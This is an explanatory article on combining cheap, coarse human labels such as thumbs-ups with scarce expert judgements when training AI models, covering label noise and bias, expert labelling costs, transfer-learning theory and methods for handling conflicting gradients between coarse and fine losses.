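# Using cheap, coarse labels to train AI systems on scarce, fine-grained human judgements

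## What makes a human judgement coarse or fine, and why are the fine ones scarce?

Developers of AI systems often want a model to reproduce a careful human judgement, such as an expert's marking of every error in a document, but can pay for only a small number of examples. To make up for the shortage, they can also train the model on rough judgements, which cost far less and exist in bulk. For example, a reader who spends five seconds on a student essay may leave a thumbs-up, while a teacher who spends two hours on it may hand back a marked-up report noting that the second paragraph misreads its source, a percentage on page three is wrong, and the conclusion holds for only one of the two cases. Either judgement, once recorded for training, is a *label*. A model meant to write reports like the teacher's can learn from a few hundred of them, and possibly also from a million thumbs-ups.

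A *fine judgement*, or fine label, is the detailed or carefully reached judgement that developers want the model to reproduce, such as the teacher's report. A *coarse judgement*, such as the thumbs-up, is a cheaper judgement of the same item, made with less detail, effort or expertise. If a developer trains the model to predict thumbs-ups only because this helps it predict reports, the thumbs-up is an *auxiliary target*. A letter grade is coarser than the report but finer than the thumbs-up, so whether it counts as coarse or fine depends on which judgement the developer ultimately wants from the model.

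### Four ways to be coarse

A label can be coarse because it has few possible values, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, which has two. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated proof grading, experts graded university-level proofs using six scores between 0 and 1, so that a basic logical failure (0.25) would not get the same score as a lapse in exposition (0.9). They also wrote a justification and marked where each error occurred.

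A label can also be coarse because it covers a large unit. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to real patients' questions, sometimes as wholes and sometimes sentence by sentence. A single rating for a long answer that mixes sound and unsound advice doesn't identify which parts are unsound. Similarly, marking only the final answer to a mathematics problem is coarser than marking each step.

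A judgement is also coarser when the same judge has less time to answer the same question. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers how probable various statements were, such as that the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. The volunteers had 15 seconds for a first answer, 60 more to revise it, and then another 180. Their quick answers were often 50 per cent, and moved towards 0 or 100 with more time. The slow answers were more accurate, though by less than the researchers had expected.

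Finally, a judgement may be coarse because the judge knows less. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares experts, students and paid online workers on the task of marking which features of a product or service a review praises or criticises. The online workers finished each study within two days, while the students took several weeks. Having three online workers label an example cost about £0.41 in total.

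A judgement can be coarse in some of these ways and fine in others. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared and ranked pieces of work from their own occupation, such as legal briefs or engineering drawings. Their judgements were coarse in their categories, because "this one is better" is about as small a label as exists, and in their unit, because the label covers the whole document. But they were fine in the expertise and time they took, with a comparison lasting 109 minutes on average.

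### Correct, noisy and biased labels

Using fewer categories or judging larger units reduces detail. Haste and inexperience can also reduce accuracy, which is a different kind of loss and needs different remedies.

A coarse label may be *correct but less detailed* than a fine one. In *Improving Span-based Question Answering Systems with Coarsely Labeled Data*, Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2018) define this as a case where every fine label corresponds to exactly one coarse label, and every coarse label narrows the possible fine labels to a subset. Their task was to find the phrase in a document that answers a question. The fine label is the phrase, and the coarse label is the paragraph that contains it. A document of ten paragraphs with 100 words each has 50,500 possible phrases (counting only those that stay within a paragraph), and the paragraph label still leaves 5,050, always including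 the right one.

A *noisy* label is sometimes wrong, in no particular direction. One hurried reader is too kind to an essay and the next is too harsh. A *biased* label is wrong in the same direction whenever items share some feature: hurried readers as a group might overrate long essays. The difference shows up when someone averages many labels. Let *f* be the score that the careful judge would give. A quick rater gives *f* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is the lean that all quick raters share on items of that kind and *e* is one rater's random slip, with average zero and variance σ². The average of *n* independent quick ratings then misses *f* by an expected squared error of

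b² + σ²/n

Adding raters reduces random error but not a bias the raters share. Suppose that random errors are typically about two points on a ten-point scale, and that quick raters also overrate long essays by one point. A single rating of a long essay is then typically off by 2.2 points. The average of a hundred ratings is off by 1.02, and even a million ratings would not bring the error below 1. A model trained on those ratings will tend to reproduce the bias, because the coarse data contain nothing that would correct it.

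This kind of bias is easy to find in practice. Evans and colleagues give the example of a video lecture that looks useful at first glance and gets Likes, but contains many errors that only hours of fact-checking would expose. Bologna and colleagues found signs that the length of a medical answer biases ratings of the whole answer, and that rating each sentence may counteract this. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians referee AI-written proofs of research-level statements. The referees repeatedly found proofs that treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the result. One hurried reader after another would probably overrate such a proof.

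A label's format doesn't show whether it is only coarse or also noisy or biased. Bologna and colleagues computed one correctness verdict per answer from the sentence ratings, failing any answer with at least one incorrect sentence, so the verdict is correct by construction relative to those ratings. A physician who reads the answer once and rates it as a whole also produces one verdict per answer, but no rule ties it to the sentences, so it may be noisy or biased too. To find out, someone has to collect both coarse and fine judgements on at least some of the same items.

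Fine labels also contain errors. In *GDPval* the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* agreed more closely on correctness when they rated sentences (about 0.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) than when they rated whole answers (0.74). On relevance they agreed less closely when they rated sentences (about 0.3) than when they rated whole answers (0.71), presumably because relevance belongs to an answer as a whole. More detailed labels are worth having only when the quality being judged can be found in specific parts of the work.

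### What a careful judgement costs

Part of the scarcity is price. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Those are rates from advertisements, and typical pay is lower. Mercor, a company that hires such experts, claims on its website an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in payments, as reported by Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*

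The price of a label depends on how long it takes to make. Patwardhan and colleagues use median wages to estimate that their 109-minute comparison costs $86, and note that this is probably too low for such experienced people. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring AI-written medical notes. They produced 3,108 rubrics that passed a consistency check, at 17.7 minutes or about $29.50 each. Evans and colleagues imagine that each label for the fact-checked lecture would take five hours, so a million of them would cost $430 million at Mercor's average rate.

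Fine judgements take longer than coarse ones, but the difference varies a good deal and is sometimes small. In *CQA-Eval*, physicians paid $25 an hour took 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 to rate six of its sentences, or roughly $1.66 against $3.19. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of individual preferences, evaluators needed under a minute to pick a category and then about five minutes more to explain the choice aloud. But in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who marked the good and bad passages in two long answers took 455 seconds, only 9 per cent more than the 419 seconds taken by annotators who just chose the better answer. Choosing already required them to read both answers closely, so marking passages added little time.

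So a coarse label does not save much if the judge still has to do all the reading. The large savings come when the judge skips the reading or the checking, and that is also when noise and bias are most likely to get in. (It follows that some projects that settle for a single preference per pair could have had the marked passages for little more.)

Fine judgements can be scarce even when there is money to pay for them, because few people may be able to make them. *QEDBENCH* drew on 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training, matched each to problems in the field they publish in, and used more than 1,000 hours of their time. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to confirm 30 referees, three for each of ten problems. The referees then met in person for two days to judge 39 proofs. It is hard to imagine building a training set of tens of thousands of examples this way.

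Language models can now do the judging, but their judgements are another cheap label with unknown patterns of error, which only careful human judgements can reveal. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes the product they tested, had a model write rubrics for $0.02 each. On the last three of seven versions of the product, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rankings about as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. They still keep the clinicians. Two rubrics can rank notes identically while rewarding different things, and the model's rubrics caught up partly because the notes had improved until even clinicians found them hard to rank. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another.

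The shortage matters most in *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems when reliable human judgement is expensive or impossible to obtain. Evans and colleagues argue that training a system to imitate human decisions is a promising route to safety only if it imitates the slow, deliberate ones.

### Training on both kinds of label

The models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A network turns its input, such as the text of an essay, into lists of numbers that capture features of the text, called the *representation*. A *head*, a small output layer, turns the representation into one prediction, such as the probability that the teacher will mark a given sentence as wrong. The *loss* measures how far the prediction is from the label. It is often the negative logarithm of the probability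 the model gave the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 yields a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters, batch after batch, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Cheng and colleagues built a network with two heads on one shared component, which turned each word of a document into a list of numbers that depended on the question and the surrounding paragraph. The fine head scored each word as a possible start or end of the answer. The coarse head combined the lists for each paragraph's words into a single list and scored the paragraph. Because both heads used the same shared representation, the paragraph labels could change the features that the phrase predictions relied on. After training, the researchers used only the fine head. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of arrangement multi-task learning, a term familiar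 since Rich Caruana's 1997 work. They call training on incomplete or unreliable labels weak supervision.

The basic objective adds the two losses:

total loss = fine loss + λ × coarse loss

The fine loss is a sum over the items with fine labels, the coarse loss is a sum over the items with coarse labels, and λ (lambda) is the weight the developer gives the coarse loss. At λ = 0 the coarse labels have no effect, and at a very large λ the model mainly learns to predict coarse labels. Because the losses are sums, the number of labels of each kind also matters. With 1,000 fine labels and 100,000 coarse ones, λ = 1 gives the coarse labels a hundred times the total weight of the fine ones, and λ = 0.01 makes the totals equal. Theory gives little guidance on choosing λ. Cheng and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one that did best on fine labels held out from training.

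*Joint training* minimises this sum on both piles at once. *Sequential training* uses the coarse labels first and the fine labels afterwards, so the teacher's reports make the last adjustments to a model already trained on a million thumbs-ups. Neither procedure estimates how wrong the coarse labels are.

*Statistical correction* uses a small set of careful judgements to correct the average of a large set of coarse ones, and it needs no shared representation. Suppose quick readers have scored 10,000 essays out of ten, and a teacher has carefully scored 200 of those essays, drawn at random. If the quick scores on those 200 are on average 0.8 points higher than the teacher's, the developer can subtract 0.8 from the average of all 10,000. The result estimates the average the teacher would have given. Its uncertainty depends partly on how much the gap between the teacher's score and the quick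 score varies from essay to essay.

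## How can a coarse label improve a fine judgement?

A million thumbs-ups on essays can help a model learn to find a paragraph that misreads its source, even though a thumbs-up doesn't identify the paragraph. This is because much of what the model has to learn is not specific to that task. A network that starts from random parameters has to build features that track what the essay claims, whether the argument is coherent and how well the evidence fits. Some of those features also predict whether a reader will like the essay, so the thumbs-ups can set the parameters that compute them. The developer then attaches a new head to predict the teacher's marks. The head needs roughly one parameter per feature, so a few hundred reports may be enough to fit it. Without the thumbs-ups, those reports would have to set every parameter in the network.

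### How many labels this saves

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) works out the saving for a simple linear case. Each item is a list of *d* numbers. The shared representation condenses them into *k* features, each a weighted sum of those numbers. Every label, coarse or fine, is a weighted sum of the *k* features plus random noise with variance σ². There are several kinds of coarse label, each with its own head.

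Training first fits the representation and all the coarse heads together, on *N* coarse labels in total. It then freezes the representation and fits only the fine head, on *n* fine labels. The excess error (the expected squared error on top of the noise that no model could predict) is of the order of

σ² × (dk/N + k/n)

compared with σ² × d/n for a model trained on the fine labels alone. Both expressions leave out constants, and the first also leaves out a logarithmic factor.

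The same pattern appears in ordinary linear regression, where the excess error is roughly the noise variance times the number of fitted weights, divided by the number of labels. All the coarse labels help to fit the representation's *d* × *k* weights, while only the fine labels can fit the *k* weights of the fine head. Without coarse labels, a model has to fit *d* weights directly to the *n* fine labels.

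Suppose each item has 1,000 inputs, 10 features matter, and the developer has 100,000 coarse labels and 500 fine ones. In units of the noise variance, the representation contributes an error of 10,000/100,000 = 0.1 and the head contributes 10/500 = 0.02, which total 0.12. With the fine labels alone, the error is 1,000/500 = 2, and the model learns nothing reliable because 500 labels are too few to determine 1,000 weights. Reaching 0.12 without coarse labels would take about 8,300 fine ones.

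Most of the remaining error in this example comes from the representation. Doubling the coarse labels would lower the total from 0.12 to 0.07, while doubling the fine labels would lower it only to 0.11. The error stays above 0.02 however many coarse labels the developer adds, because the developer still has only 500 fine labels to fit the head. By the same formula, the two-step procedure beats training on the fine labels alone only when there are more than about 5,000 coarse labels, or roughly *k* for each fine one.

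### Why a million thumbs-ups may not be enough

The formula implicitly requires the coarse labels to be varied. Suppose an essay has ten features, including the accuracy of its figures, its fairness to its sources and its clarity, and the thumbs-up depends on a weighted total of all ten. A network can then predict the thumbs-ups as well as possible by computing only that total. Geometrically, the features span a ten-dimensional space, and a single yes/no target fixes one direction in it. The other nine directions have no effect on the thumbs-up, so no number of thumbs-ups will reveal them. If the teacher's mark depends only on fairness to sources, the network has learned only a total that mixes fairness with the other nine features.

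Du and colleagues therefore assume that the heads of the coarse tasks cover all *k* directions and cover none much more weakly than the rest. Their theorem also requires at least 2*k* coarse tasks, each with considerably more than *d* labels. In the worked example, that could mean 20 different coarse judgements with 5,000 labels each.

A label with several categories can replace several tasks, and Du and colleagues note that their analysis extends to such labels if the categories are diverse enough. In the linear model, a label with *K* categories can determine at most *K* − 1 directions. A five-star rating could therefore determine four, but in practice the stars probably all measure overall quality and determine little more than one.

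*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) expresses this condition as a number, ν (nu). It measures how much loss is added by using the learned representation instead of the true one. The first measure is the average loss added across the coarse tasks when each task has its best possible head. The second is the most loss added on any fine task the developer might care about. The coarse tasks are diverse to degree ν if the second measure is never more than the first divided by ν, plus a small constant. When ν is close to zero, a network can do almost perfectly on every coarse task and still fail at the fine judgement.

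Their guarantee covers yes/no labels and deep networks as well as linear regression. In exchange, it is weaker, because its error terms shrink with the square root of the number of labels, more slowly than those in the formula above.

Under this definition, a single coarse target can be enough for some sets of fine tasks. If quick and careful scores depend on the same features in the same proportions, and the quick scores are just noisier, then the one direction that the quick scores determine is the direction the developer needs. But to prepare a model to write marked-up reports, a developer would probably do better to ask quick readers several questions (are the figures right, does the conclusion follow, is it clear?) than to collect another million thumbs-up ratings.

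### When each fine label goes further

Coarse labels can also make the error fall faster as fine labels are added. In many learning problems the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of fine labels, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels. At a rate of 1/n, it takes only ten times as many. Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) proved in *Strength from Weakness* that coarse labels can improve the rate from 1/√n to 1/n. Their procedure trains a network on the coarse labels, then passes its features and the item itself to a second model trained on the fine labels.

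The proof needs two assumptions about how the coarse and fine tasks relate. The first, known as the central condition, concerns an ideal set of features from which a linear head would predict every coarse label correctly. Given those features and the item, one fine predictor *f*\* must be so clearly the best that rivals seldom beat it. Formally, there is some η > 0 such that for every rival *f*

average of exp(−η × (loss of *f* − loss of *f*\*)) ≤ 1

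An item on which the rival does better contributes a term greater than 1 to this average, and that term grows exponentially with the rival's lead, so such items have to be rare. The condition tends to hold when the item and the ideal features together almost determine the fine label.

The second assumption is that small changes to the features have little effect on the fine task if they have little effect on the coarse one. For any item, the fine losses from two versions of the features differ by at most a constant times the difference between their coarse predictions.

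Suppose the error on the coarse task shrinks as 1/√N, which is typical. The fine error then shrinks as 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the number of coarse labels grows at least as fast as n² (for categories) or n⁴ (for continuous scores). Keeping this rate requires four times as many coarse labels for categories, or sixteen times as many for continuous scores, each time the number of fine labels doubles. If the number of coarse labels grows only in proportion to the number of fine ones, the fine error is guaranteed to shrink only as 1/√n for categories and n^(−1/4) for continuous scores.

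When the coarse label is a category, the second assumption requires that any two versions of the features that lead to the same category give exactly the same fine loss. The features can then affect the fine prediction only through the category, so any information that distinguishes two items within a category has to come from the items themselves. The theorem therefore explains how knowing the category speeds up fine learning, but it gives no reason to expect coarse training to produce features that distinguish a maple from an oak.

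Robinson and colleagues did find faster learning in experiments on images. One used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 groups such as trees (maple, oak, palm, pine and willow). They used the groups as coarse labels and fitted the error on the 100 classes to a curve proportional to n^−γ, where n is the number of fine labels. The exponent γ was 0.45 without coarse labels and 0.70 when the number of coarse labels grew with n². Ten times as many fine labels therefore divided the error by about 2.8 in the first case and about 5 in the second.

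Noisy labels did even better on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. A network that was right 90 per cent of the time stood in for a careless annotator, and γ rose from 0.46 to 0.97. This fits the diversity condition, since a noisy label still separates all ten classes, but the two collections also differ in other ways. These exponents somewhat overstate the benefit of adding fine labels, because the number of coarse labels also grows along each curve and accounts for part of the improvement.

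### What coarse training throws away

A network can learn to predict a coarse label while discarding differences that the fine judgement needs. If the label is "dog", the correct output is the same for a husky and a poodle, so the loss doesn't reward the network for representing them differently. Long training can lead to *neural collapse*, in which the final-layer representations of all items with the same label converge towards a single point. A fine head using those representations would then be unable to distinguish between items that share a label.

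*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) finds that the collapse is less complete than it appears. The small variation that remains can still reflect the structure of the data, for example in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only five coarse labels.

Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels*, measured how much fine detail networks capture when trained only on coarse labels. For each test image, they checked whether the image with the most similar representation belonged to the same fine class. They used CIFAR-100, product photographs from eBay, and ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For comparison, they trained some networks to distinguish each image from all the others, which needs no human labels, and some on both this task and the coarse labels. The table gives the percentage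 of nearest images that belonged to the right fine class.

| Training task | CIFAR-100 (20 coarse, 100 fine classes) | Products (12 coarse, 13,160 fine) | ImageNet (11 coarse, 1,000 fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual images only | 13.6 | 25.5 | 42.8 |
| Coarse classes only | 37.1 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Both | 57.0 | 35.8 | 51.4 |
| Fine classes | 71.8 | 46.5 | 66.4 |

On CIFAR-100, the network trained on coarse classes found a neighbour from the right group 81 per cent of the time, but one from the right fine class only 37 per cent of the time. Each group contains five fine classes, so a network that kept no detail within the groups would have found the right fine class about 16 per cent of the time by chance. Coarse training therefore lost a good part of the detail, but far from all of it.

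A second test on ImageNet comes closer to the two-step procedure in the theory. Xu and colleagues froze the features and fitted a linear head to the 1,000 fine classes. The head reached 60.4 per cent accuracy on features learned from the 11 coarse classes, 70.4 per cent on features from the combined tasks, and 76.2 per cent on features learned from the fine classes. In the linear theory 11 categories could fix at most ten directions, so 60.4 per cent is surprisingly good. Real networks evidently pick up, or fail to erase, a great deal that the coarse label does not require. (The head did have all of ImageNet's fine labels to learn from, around 1.2 million, which is hardly a shortage.)

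A network can also lack detail because it never learned it. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of telling cats from dogs. Most cat pictures show features common to all cats, such as the shape of the ears. Once a network has learned those, its loss is low, and further training does little to teach it the coat of a particular breed, which might be the only clue in a close-up of fur.

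The proof by Hong, Cui and colleagues concerns a small two-layer network and artificial images made of patches, some carrying a feature of the whole class and some a feature of the breed. For any practical length of training, a network trained on class labels keeps making errors on images that lack the class feature, while one trained on breed labels gets almost all of them right. The setting is deliberately extreme, because the training set contains only easy images. The proof also assumes that the labels contain no errors, which would not be true of thumbs-ups. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), a later version of the paper, states this assumption explicitly.

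One experiment in the 2023 paper varied only how detailed the labels were. The researchers took a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many images and 21,843 classes, and merged classes step by step using a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts. They pretrained a network on each set of labels, then trained it further on the standard 1,000 classes and measured its accuracy on those. Accuracy was 82.5 per cent after pretraining with all the classes, 80.3 with 2,281, 77.5 with 519 and 72.8 with 38. Without pretraining on the larger collection, it was 77.9 per cent.

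When the pretraining labels were coarser than the target labels, pretraining on ten times as many images gave no benefit, and with 38 coarse classes it made the fine judgement worse, which is called *negative transfer*. But there were more than a million fine labels, which could teach most of the useful features on their own. The result is therefore weak evidence about a project with 500 fine labels, where even 38 coarse classes might help.

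Extra categories help only if they follow real differences. Hong and colleagues pretrained networks on wildlife photographs labelled with biological categories, automatically formed clusters, or randomly assigned classes. The target task was to sort organisms into 11 broad groups. Pretraining on random classes did worst, and biological categories did best once there were more than about a hundred. Performance fell again when the categories were very fine, presumably because the network then learned trivial details of individual pictures.

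Coarse pretraining can add little even when there are fewer fine labels. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better? (2018)* tests this on Stanford Cars, which has fewer than 10,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 196 combinations of make, model and year. ImageNet has more pictures of cars, but in only ten classes, such as sports car. A network trained on Stanford Cars from scratch reached 92.7 per cent accuracy, and one pretrained on ImageNet first reached 93.3 per cent. On a similar collection of aircraft photographs, the figures were 88.8 and 89.0 per cent.

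One remedy is to add a task that forces the network to keep the detail, as Xu and colleagues did with individual images. Joint training on coarse and fine labels can also preserve detail, because the fine loss rises whenever the network discards something the fine labels depend on. However, the two losses may push the shared parameters in conflicting directions.

### Using a coarse label as a constraint

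Cheng and colleagues tested paragraph labels on text and found a modest gain through the shared representation and a larger one by another route. They used SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles. In the smaller of two settings, 5 per cent of the original data was labelled with the exact answer phrase and another 20 per cent with only the paragraph that contains it. The F1 score measures how much the predicted phrase overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

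With phrase labels alone, the score was 50.3. Adding the paragraph labels through a second head raised it to 53.2, whereas phrase labels for the same extra questions would have raised it to 64.1. In the larger setting, with 20 per cent fine and 70 per cent coarse labels, the three scores were 62.0, 64.2 and 71.2. In both settings, the paragraph labels gave between a fifth and a quarter of the improvement that phrase labels on the same questions would have given.

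The better method drops the coarse head and uses the known relation between the two labels. At each training step, the model assigns a probability to every phrase in the document. The procedure sets the probability of every phrase outside the correct paragraph to zero, scales up the rest to add to one, and trains the model towards these new targets. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a phrase in the first paragraph, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two phrases in the second. If the label points to the second paragraph, the targets are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This method raised the scores to 54.9 and 65.8, achieving a third and two fifths of the possible improvement respectively.

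The two-headed model learned the coarse task well from the coarsely labelled questions, but carried only part of what it learned over to the fine task. It was marginally the best at ranking the right paragraph first, yet its probabilities for phrases were further from the truth than those of the better method. The better method stated the relation between the two tasks explicitly, so the model did not have to learn it.

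This works because a paragraph label is correct and rules out specific answers. A thumbs-up on an essay rules out hardly any of the reports a teacher might write. When a coarse label is wrong, the procedure sets the probability of the right answer to zero, so noisy or biased labels need to lower an answer's probability without ruling it out, or be corrected using fine labels.

### Do pretrained language models still gain?

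These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. The image networks of Hong and colleagues started from random parameters, and the question-answering model of Cheng and colleagues started with little more than pretrained word vectors. A developer today would start from a language model already trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The next word is itself a very fine label, with tens of thousands of possible values, and predicting it well draws on grammar, facts, tone and argument. In terms of the linear formula, pretraining has already removed most of the dk/N term. The remaining term, k/n, depends only on the fine labels, so coarse labels should help less.

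Language models also seem to keep the kind of detail that coarse training discards. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) examined the representations inside 14 models. Differences between occurrences of the same token (a word or piece of a word) in different contexts made up 79 to 91 per cent of the total variance, while differences between broad categories of token made up 4 to 12 per cent. Abrahao argues that this variation within a token is stored information that the model needs, not a failure to collapse. The study trained no models on coarse labels, so it supports only the premise that models already contain the fine-grained features.

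A model that already has the right features must still learn which of them a judge cares about. A language model's representation often contains several thousand numbers. With *k* = 4,000 and 500 fine labels, k/n is 8, worse than the 2 that fine labels alone gave in the earlier example. Coarse labels could help by narrowing down which features matter. Du and colleagues analyse a case in which the representation is large but the tasks draw on only a few combinations of its features. Training on the coarse tasks gives the useful features a larger scale, and a penalty on large weights then makes the fine head rely on them. A coarse label that rules out specific answers should also keep some of its value, because it adds a fact about the item that pretraining could not supply.

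However, further training on a narrow target such as a thumbs-up could make a model lose detail it learned in pretraining, since the coarse loss doesn't reward keeping it. A direct test would give a strong language model a fixed set of fine labels, vary the number of coarse ones, and compare the results with training on the fine labels alone. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect this way. The theory suggests that any remaining gain from coarse labels would come mainly from learning what the judge values, and would be largest when fine labels number in the hundreds.

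## What happens in training when the coarse and the fine labels disagree?

Negative transfer is a risk when coarse and fine labels disagree, though separate heads can accommodate some of the disagreement. If quick readers reward a confident tone and the teacher distrusts it, one feature that tracks tone can serve both heads, with a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other. A single head that predicts both kinds of score can't weight the feature differently for each. But even separate heads don't ensure that the network learns the features the teacher's scores depend on. The coarse loss may fall fastest if the network represents essays that the teacher would tell apart in the same way, or uses its limited capacity to track tone instead of sources.

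### One step of training

A *gradient* lists how fast a loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Suppose a network has only two shared parameters. The fine gradient is (1, 0) and the coarse gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Lowering the first parameter reduces the fine loss but increases the coarse loss.

For a small step, the fine loss falls by the step size times the dot product of the fine gradient and the gradient that training follows. (The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) With the fine loss alone, the dot product is 1. Joint training follows the combined gradient (1 − 0.6λ, 0.8λ), so progress on the fine loss is

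1 − 0.6λ

At λ = 1 this is 0.4, so the coarse labels have cut progress by 60 per cent. Progress stops at λ of about 1.67, and above that each step increases the fine loss. Both gradients here have length 1. If the coarse gradient were twice as long, progress would stop at half that λ, about 0.83.

The same arithmetic applies to a network with billions of parameters. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, and in the example it is −0.6.

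A slow step need not do lasting harm, because the gradients change during training. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². Starting from θ = −20, both losses push θ upwards until it reaches 0, two thirds of the way to the target. After that, the auxiliary loss pulls it back towards 0. If the auxiliary loss has weight λ, the weighted sum is lowest at θ = 10/(1 + λ), so training stops at 5 when λ = 1 and at about 9.1 when λ = 0.1, however long it runs.

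### Why the right weight depends on the number of fine labels

A small λ looks like the obvious remedy, but how small it should be depends on how much the fine labels can teach on their own. Suppose the model has to learn a single number, the score that essays of a certain kind deserve. Averaging *n* fine labels with random variance σ² leaves an expected squared error of σ²/n, while the coarse labels are so numerous that only their shared bias *b* remains. If each loss is the average squared error over its own labels, joint training settles on a weighted average of the two estimates, with expected squared error

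(σ²/n + λ²b²) / (1 + λ)²

The error is lowest when λ = σ²/(n b²). With σ = 2, b = 1 and four fine labels, the best weight λ is 1, which gives an error of 0.5, compared with 1.0 from the fine labels alone. With 100 fine labels, the best weight is 0.04. A developer who keeps λ at 1 then gets an error of 0.26, more than six times the 0.04 from the fine labels alone.

A biased coarse label can be well worth using when fine labels are very scarce, but at the same weight it can do harm once there are more fine labels. A weight tuned in a small pilot will therefore usually be too high for the full project.

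### Changing the gradients

Some methods leave λ alone and change the gradients whenever they conflict. PCGrad, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. For the fine gradient **f** and the coarse gradient **c**, the replacement for **f** is

**f** − (**f**·**c** / |**c**|²) **c**

and the replacement for **c** swaps the two letters. In the example, **f** becomes (0.64, 0.48) and **c** becomes (0, 0.8). Their sum is (0.64, 1.28), and progress on the fine loss rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

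PCGrad treats both tasks as equally important, so it still loses 36 per cent of the progress on the fine task. A developer who cares only about the fine judgement could change only the coarse gradient. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues go further and drop the coarse gradient at any step where the cosine is negative. The table compares the progress from one step under each rule (a negative number means the loss rises).

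| Rule when gradients conflict | Fine loss, λ = 1 | Coarse loss, λ = 1 | Fine loss, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| PCGrad | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Project only the coarse gradient | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Drop the coarse gradient | 1.00 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

PCGrad's advantage at λ = 1 is smaller than it seems. Its combined gradient, (0.64, 1.28), is exactly 1.6 times the plain sum, (0.4, 0.8), so PCGrad takes a longer step in the same direction, as plain addition would with a higher learning rate. At λ = 2, PCGrad moves in the same direction as plain addition with λ at about 1.18. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that PCGrad amounts to changing the weights on the losses from step to step.

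Yu and colleagues expect conflict between gradients to do harm only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss has high curvature. A step then helps the dominant task less than expected and harms the other task more. But their aim is good average performance on all tasks. When only the fine task matters, conflict alone reduces progress, as the example shows.

With small enough steps, training under the rule that drops conflicting gradients is still guaranteed to converge to a local minimum of the main loss. The guarantee doesn't cover how fast training converges, and it applies to the loss on the training items, which is a poor guide to performance on new items when there are few training items.

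Du, Czarnecki and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of ImageNet classes, where recognising one class was the main task and recognising the other was the auxiliary task. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as trimarans and catamarans, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. For a dissimilar pair, adding the two losses together lowered accuracy on the main task. With the rule, accuracy eventually matched that of training on the main task alone, but the rule took about 15,000 steps to start blocking the harm.

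Noise may be one reason for the delay, because each step estimates the gradients from a small batch of items. The same noise can make the rule discard useful information. In another experiment, agents learned to navigate small grid mazes with a trained agent's choices as the auxiliary target. When the trained agent was an ideal guide, adding the losses worked better than checking the cosine.

### Learning the weights from held-out fine labels

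*Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (Navon, Achituve and colleagues, 2020) introduces AuxiLearn, which keeps a few fine-labelled items out of training and uses them to choose the weights in the combined loss. It alternates between training the model for some steps on that loss and updating the weights. To update a weight, it estimates how the trained parameters would shift if the weight rose slightly, and raises the weight if that shift would lower the fine loss on the held-out items.

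For a single coarse loss, and a model already fully trained on the fine labels, a small increase in λ from zero helps if

**h** · H⁻¹**c** > 0

Here **h** is the gradient of the fine loss on the held-out items, **c** is the coarse gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The cosine-based rule uses the fine gradient on the training items instead of **h**. That gradient is close to zero once the model has fitted those items, even if it does badly on new ones.

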